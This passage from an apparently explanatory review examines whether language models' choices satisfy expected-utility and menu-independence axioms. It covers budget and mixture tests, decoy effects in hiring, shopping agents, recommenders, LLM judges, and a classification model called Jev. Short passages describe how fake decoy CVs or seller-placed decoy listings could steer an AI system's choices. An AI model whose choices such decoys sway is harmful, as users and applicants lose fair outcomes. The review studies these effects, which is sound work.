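Andrews also recommends checking a model's answers as a set, but by asking it to divide a budget instead of choosing between two lotteries. The questions don't have to state probabilities. The researcher checks whether there is a set of probabilities and a utility function that is not risk-seeking that together would explain all the purchases.

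Suppose a coin may be biased, and each ticket for heads or tails pays $5 if the coin lands on that side. A model makes these purchases:

| Budget | Price of a heads ticket | Price of a tails ticket | Heads tickets | Tails tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2 | $1 | 11 | 8 |
| $80 | $1 | $2 | 20 | 30 |

In the first case, the model buys more heads tickets even though they cost twice as much as tails tickets. For a buyer who doesn't seek risk, this makes sense only if heads is at least twice as likely as tails. The second purchase makes sense only if tails is at least twice as likely as heads, so no single belief about the coin can explain both.

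Andrews measures the size of a violation by which differences between payoffs must be ignored to remove the contradiction. Here the researcher would have to ignore the difference between 11 tickets and 8, which gives a score of 8/11, or 0.73. A score of 1 means no violation. Andrews proposes using the shortfall from 1 to evaluate models and as a penalty in training.

Many earlier budget experiments used a weaker standard, which requires only that some consistent ranking of bundles explain the purchases. The two purchases in the table meet it, because the second bundle would have cost $70 at the first set of prices and the model had only $30. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on an index for this weaker standard. Agent one would get a perfect score because it ranks every bundle consistently, so GPT-3.5's high score is almost no evidence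 about mixture independence. When Andrews revised his paper in August 2026, it appeared that no one had tested language models against the stronger standard.

A model can fail the stronger test while maximising expected utility if it enjoys risk or answers as a different person each time. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions. He also counts it as a violation when a model changes its answer because the wording changed. That is reasonable for judging a model's reliability, but it doesn't distinguish sensitivity to wording from violations of independence.

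A set of answers can fail to fit expected utility for reasons other than a violation of independence. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested the axioms of expected utility together on people. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from two more basic requirements, which are to rank lotteries consistently and to prefer those that offer better chances of more money. The same may be true of models that answer without reasoning, given how often they ignore the amounts at stake. Researchers should therefore check whether a model's answers fit any sensible ranking of lotteries before attributing a failure to independence.

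### A mixture test that allows for noise

Random errors can make a language model's common-ratio choices appear to violate the independence axiom, just as they can with people's choices, because mixing a common lottery into both options shrinks the difference in value between them but not the errors.

Lim and Strzalecki avoid the problem by changing the first question so that the gap is the same size in both. With Kahneman and Tversky's prizes, their design looks like this:

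| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Difference in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first problem | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 | $200 |
| New first problem | $3,000 for sure | 20% chance of $4,000, 75% chance of $3,000 | $50 |
| Second problem | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | $50 |

In both problems, moving from the safer option to the riskier one now removes a 25% chance of $3,000 and adds a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. The difference in expected utility is therefore the same in both problems for any utility function, so equal noise should lead to equal choice probabilities. The prediction also holds if the noise is a utility function that varies from one answer to the next, as long as it varies in the same way for both problems.

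Agent one still fails because it values the new gamble at about 2,640 and takes the sure $3,000, but prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second problem. With an open-weight model, the researcher can correct for option order and compare the log-odds in the two problems. A clear difference would count against expected utility, even if the model favoured the same option in both, and even if it were nearly indifferent.

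The new pair is a common-consequence pair, because the two problems differ only in whether the shared 75% chance pays $3,000 or nothing. In people, the common-consequence effect is less reliable than the common-ratio effect and often goes in the opposite direction. A model could pass with these prizes and fail with others, so the test needs more than one pair.

The new first problem also takes longer to describe because its gamble has three outcomes. If the longer wording makes a model's answers noisier, that alone can make the two choice probabilities differ. The control described earlier, which splits one outcome into two equal parts, can test whether the length of the second problem matters.

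## Added options in hiring, recommendation, judging and commercial decision models

Menu independence also applies to options that are not lotteries. Researchers have tested it on models that choose between job candidates, films, written answers and categories for customer messages. These options have no probabilities to mix, so the results are not evidence about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, but they help show how models process a list. If a model assesses each option separately, adding one should leave the odds between the others unchanged, whether the options are job candidates or lotteries. If it reads the options together, adding a lottery to a list could also change the odds between the others.

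The size of an effect may differ between these decisions and choices between lotteries, though. A model can calculate with a lottery's stated probabilities and payoffs, but most choices between films or candidates don't include such numbers. A third candidate or answer can also provide information about the other two, as the snails did about the chef.

### Decoys among job candidates

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of a decoy effect in models that chose between products by price and quality. Valkanova and Yordanov then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as recruiters for six jobs. In the nursing example, one candidate had 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and the other had 6 and 3. The prompt described the two skills as equally important. The decoy was a third candidate with 2 years of clinical decision-making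 and 5 of patient care. The first candidate had more experience than the decoy in both skills, while the second had more only in clinical decision-making.

The researchers put the candidates in every possible order and averaged the results. They read GPT-3.5's token probabilities and sampled 600 answers per menu from GPT-4. Adding the decoy raised the dominating candidate's share in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in every job except mechanical engineer for GPT-4. These increases violate regularity as well as shifting the odds.

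These results are not necessarily preference reversals. The clearest reversal occurred for only one job, nursing, and one order, with the decoy at the top of the list. GPT-4 went from almost never choosing the candidate who dominates the decoy to almost always choosing her. But the decoy also pushed the other two candidates down a place, so position may explain part of the change.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy for the other candidate shifted choices towards that candidate, and a decoy that both candidates dominated had little influence. In the portfolio experiment, an option dominated by both others changed GPT-4o's odds more than fivefold. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the portfolio score measures the size of a shift regardless of its direction, while opposite shifts can cancel out in the hiring study's average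 shares.

The decoy's gender, an irrelevant detail that the prompt indicated with "his" or "her", could also matter. GPT-3.5 favoured the dominating candidate only when the decoy had the same gender, while GPT-4 showed no consistent difference between same-gender and different-gender decoys.

A long warning about the decoy effect did not significantly reduce the bias, on average, in either model. The warning explained the effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore any that another candidate dominated. But the prompt also required a single letter as the answer, so the models could not work through the advice before answering. A model in thinking mode might do better.

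The effect gives applicants a reason to cheat, because submitting a slightly worse fake CV alongside the real one could improve the real one's chances. An applicant's outdated CV could have the same effect by accident if it is still in the recruiter's database.

Later work found similar effects in other models. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models and found attraction, repulsion and compromise effects. Each effect occurred at somewhat different positions of the added option than in people. The added option still affected the models' answers when the researchers asked for suggestions and lists of pros and cons instead of a choice.

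### Shopping agents

Decoys can affect shopping agents, which choose and buy products for users on websites, as well as models answering written questions. Kevin Bösch tested decoys on agents that operate a screen by clicking, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the decoys systematically influenced which products the agents chose.

Controlling for order is harder on a web page, because an extra product usually moves the others. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents picked a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. A new listing that pushes a product into the bottom half could therefore reduce that product's sales even if the agent ignored the new listing's price and quality. The paper also treats decoys as a way for sellers to exploit agents, and cites shifts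 of 20–30% in human choices. Those shifts are well above the effect of a single decoy in the experiments with gambles.

Experimenters who add an option also have to keep the other features of the page the same. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had three commercial decision models buy groceries, choosing between two products in each of six categories. When the shop had already selected one of the products, the models kept it 97.5% to 99.9% of the time. When one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 75% to 96% of the time. Without either nudge, they chose the same products 47% to 49% of the time. The menu always had two products, so the study did not test menu independence. But an experimenter who adds a decoy and accidentally changes the default could mistake the default's effect for the decoy's.

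*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models a choice between a standard product and a more expensive, better one, and varied the description of the purchase. One version might call it a treat, and another an ordinary purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after a cue about enjoyment as after a practical one. The study did not find that larger models or models in thinking mode were reliably less sensitive to these cues.

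The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to these cues as the smallest. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Thinking mode did not reduce the effect in any Qwen 3 model and increased it in two. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model.

Sun and colleagues varied the purchase cue but always offered two products, so their results do not show whether scale or thinking reduces the effect of an added option. A cue can also be a good reason to choose differently, since someone buying a treat probably cares more about quality. Reasoning tends to move a model's choices between lotteries towards expected value, but a model cannot calculate whether better jam is worth the extra money. Near-indifference matters in both settings, because the cues had the largest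 effect when the model was least certain without them.

### Film recommendations and Sen's conditions

A recommender picks items from a list that changes from one user to the next. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (2026), Upadhyay built recommendation tasks from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of film ratings, and gave them to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The rate at which they violated the preference axioms varied by model.

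| Condition | Requirement | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | Other films do not change the preference between two films | 30–59% |
| Sen's α (contraction) | A film chosen from a long list is still chosen after other films are removed | 37–65% |
| Sen's β (expansion) | If two films tie for best on a short list, a longer list makes both best or neither | 4–6% |
| Transitivity | Choices between pairs do not form a cycle | 5–13% |

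A model that picked films at random would violate α half the time if the shorter list had two films, and two thirds of the time if it had three. Its choices between pairs would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three films. The models were therefore much more consistent than chance when they compared pairs, but some of their choices from longer lists were not clearly better than chance. The low violation rate for β is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the condition applies only when two films tie.

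Sampling noise could cause many of the α violations. Suppose a model recommends three films 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the odds between any two films don't depend on what else is listed. If a researcher removes a film the model did not pick and asks again, the model will pick a different film 45% of the time. But its pairwise choices would also form cycles in 21% of cases, a higher rate than any of the four models tested produced. Noise can therefore fully explain the violations only if it was greater with lists than with pairs.

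Position bias is another possible explanation. If the researcher kept the films in a fixed order, a model that always picked the first of two films and the last of three would violate α every time but never produce a cycle. To treat the rates as evidence about preferences, a researcher would need to vary the order and repeat identical questions. The rates also combine large and small changes in probability, so they don't predict how often a model would reverse its preference between two lotteries.

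### Judges that compare three answers

Developers often use one language model to rank other models' answers, to compare models and produce training data. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the third answer in such a ranking affects the order of the other two. Two Llama 3 models ranked answers A, B and C to a prompt, and then A, B and D. The researchers counted a reversal when a model put A above B in one ranking and below it in the other.

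| Judge | Reversals with the third answer last | Reversals with the third answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The judges reversed their ranking of A and B, which is more than a shift in odds. A and B kept the same positions when D replaced C, so a change of position cannot have caused the reversals. But keeping the order fixed does not remove position bias, because a judge that always ranked A above B for coming earlier would appear perfectly consistent. The test also compares two sets of three answers, so it cannot show whether adding a third answer to the original pair raised either one's share. As with the films, the right baseline would be how often the judges change their rankings when given the same list again.

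The models process text from left to right, which may explain why the rates are higher when the third answer comes first. In that position, it can affect how the models represent A and B. When it comes last, they have already represented A and B, so it can affect only the final comparison.

Some of the reversals may be reasonable. If answers A and B give different results for an arithmetic problem, and C gives the same result as B with clearer working, C may help the judge see that A is wrong. A third lottery cannot reveal an error in the first two this way, so the rates for judges are a poor guide to how often an added lottery would cause a mistake.

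Scoring each answer on its own prevents the problem because the prompt never includes a third answer. Separate scores are also less affected by style. When Tripathi's team rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, the judges' pairwise preference changed in about 35% of cases, but the order changed in only 9% when the answers were scored separately. Asking for scores instead of rankings may not be enough if the items appear together in the prompt. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) found decoy effects in models' ratings of the credibility of medical information.

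### The test of Jev

The most thorough of these tests concerns Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes it as a model for "fast, structured decisions that software can use directly". Jev returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text.

Rajput and colleagues used 2,500 items, mostly customer requests that Jev had to put into the right category. For each one they offered the correct label and the wrong label that Jev had found most plausible, then added a third. They measured odds shifts on the 647 items where both original labels had received at least 5%. Before collecting the data, they registered five predictions:

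- One added option shifts the odds by more than noise does.
- The shifts have a consistent direction.
- The shifts grow with the length of the list.
- Other questions in the same request have no effect.
- A separate yes/no question about each option removes the shifts without reducing accuracy.

The results supported all but the last. The table shows the effects of adding one option on two sets of requests, one about banking and one covering many subjects. The typical shift is a root mean square, with run-to-run noise subtracted. The last column covers all 1,000 banking requests, including those with an obvious answer.

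| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds | Average shift towards the correct label | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

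A shift of 0.20 changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, and a shift of 0.52 changes them by a factor of 1.7. Most of these shifts did not change the top choice. It changed more often on the close banking requests, in 14% to 16% of cases for the first four kinds of option and in 31% for the paraphrase. Repeating an identical question changed the top choice in about 1% of all requests.

When the researchers added a paraphrase, Jev sometimes switched to the paraphrase itself instead of the other original label. The unrelated topic received at most 0.1% of the probability, so nearly all the changes it caused must have been between the original two labels. The researchers counted a change if it occurred in either of two orders, which makes the rates somewhat higher than they would be for a single question.

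*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that Jev loses substantially more correct answers when the options change order than when the same list is repeated. Rajput and colleagues therefore averaged matched orders before comparing menus. The average shift was still larger with the paraphrase at the top of the list (0.57) than at the bottom (0.36).

Jev's probabilities are rounded to steps of 0.01, which makes log-odds unreliable near 0 and 1. A move from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while a move from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by about 0.7. A probability of zero would make the log-odds infinite, so the researchers added 0.005 to every probability. The results were similar when they added 0.01 instead, and when they kept only items where the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.10. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the shifts.

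### Near-duplicates, decoys and longer lists

The paraphrase is like the second bus in Debreu's example. The fixed-odds prediction assumes that Jev rates the paraphrase as highly as the original wording. Jev's averages match neither that prediction nor the one for a perfect substitute.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Prediction with fixed odds | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
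| Prediction for a perfect substitute | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The odds of the correct label against the wrong one rose from 1.9 to 2.7 when a rewording of the wrong one was added, which clearly violates Luce's condition. But keeping the odds fixed would have been worse, because the correct label would have lost a quarter of its share to the rewording. An odds shift may be just as sensible when someone adds a copy of a lottery.

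Rajput's team call their added labels decoys, but none is a dominated option, because categories for customer messages have no price or quality on which one could beat another. The label similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer, as a second bus draws riders from the first. This result does not show how Jev would respond to a lottery with a smaller prize and a lower probability of winning it than one of the others. The researchers leave dominated options and a test of regularity to future work.

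Longer lists had larger effects. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 on a list of four to 1.02 on a list of 255, and accuracy fell from 85% with two options to 81%. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same request made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the options, not just from a longer request.

Two other systems support the view that menu effects arise when a model reads the options together, which is also how researchers usually present lotteries. Kev-4B, an open model, scores each option separately and then scales the scores to add up to one. A single added option shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.70 to 1.10 for a small Qwen model that read all the options in one prompt. However, separate scoring was less accurate on long lists. As unrelated padding extended the list to 255 options, Kev-4B's accuracy on the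 close items fell from 75% to 58%, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%.

### When an odds shift changes what a system does

An odds shift can matter even if the favourite stays the same. Suppose a bank's software answers a message automatically when one category gets at least 70%, and otherwise passes it to an employee. For one message, Jev gives 72% to "card not arrived" and 28% to "lost card". The bank then adds a category for mortgage advice, which gets almost no probability but lowers the log-odds of "card not arrived" against "lost card" by 0.2. The odds fall from 2.57 to 2.11 and the probability of "card not arrived" falls to 68%, so the software now passes the message to an employee.

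A shift in the other direction could make the software act on a message that an employee would otherwise have checked. A test that recorded only the top category would miss both changes. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists "confidence-gated routing" among the patterns for using Jev, so thresholds like these are an expected part of using it.

The choice of score can add to the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that Jev also returns a confidence value, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If such a value adjusts for the number of options, it can change even when the probabilities do not. For example, adding a third option with zero probability to a 50–50 split can raise the value above 0, because the split is no longer even across all the options.

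Rajput and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities only within one list of options and resetting the threshold whenever the list changes. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option reduced the shifts to below 0.02, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. They therefore suggest using the list to pick the answer and the yes/no questions to get comparable scores.

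Those scores need their own threshold. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning the thresholds for Jev's yes/no answers raised its score on a test of unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.
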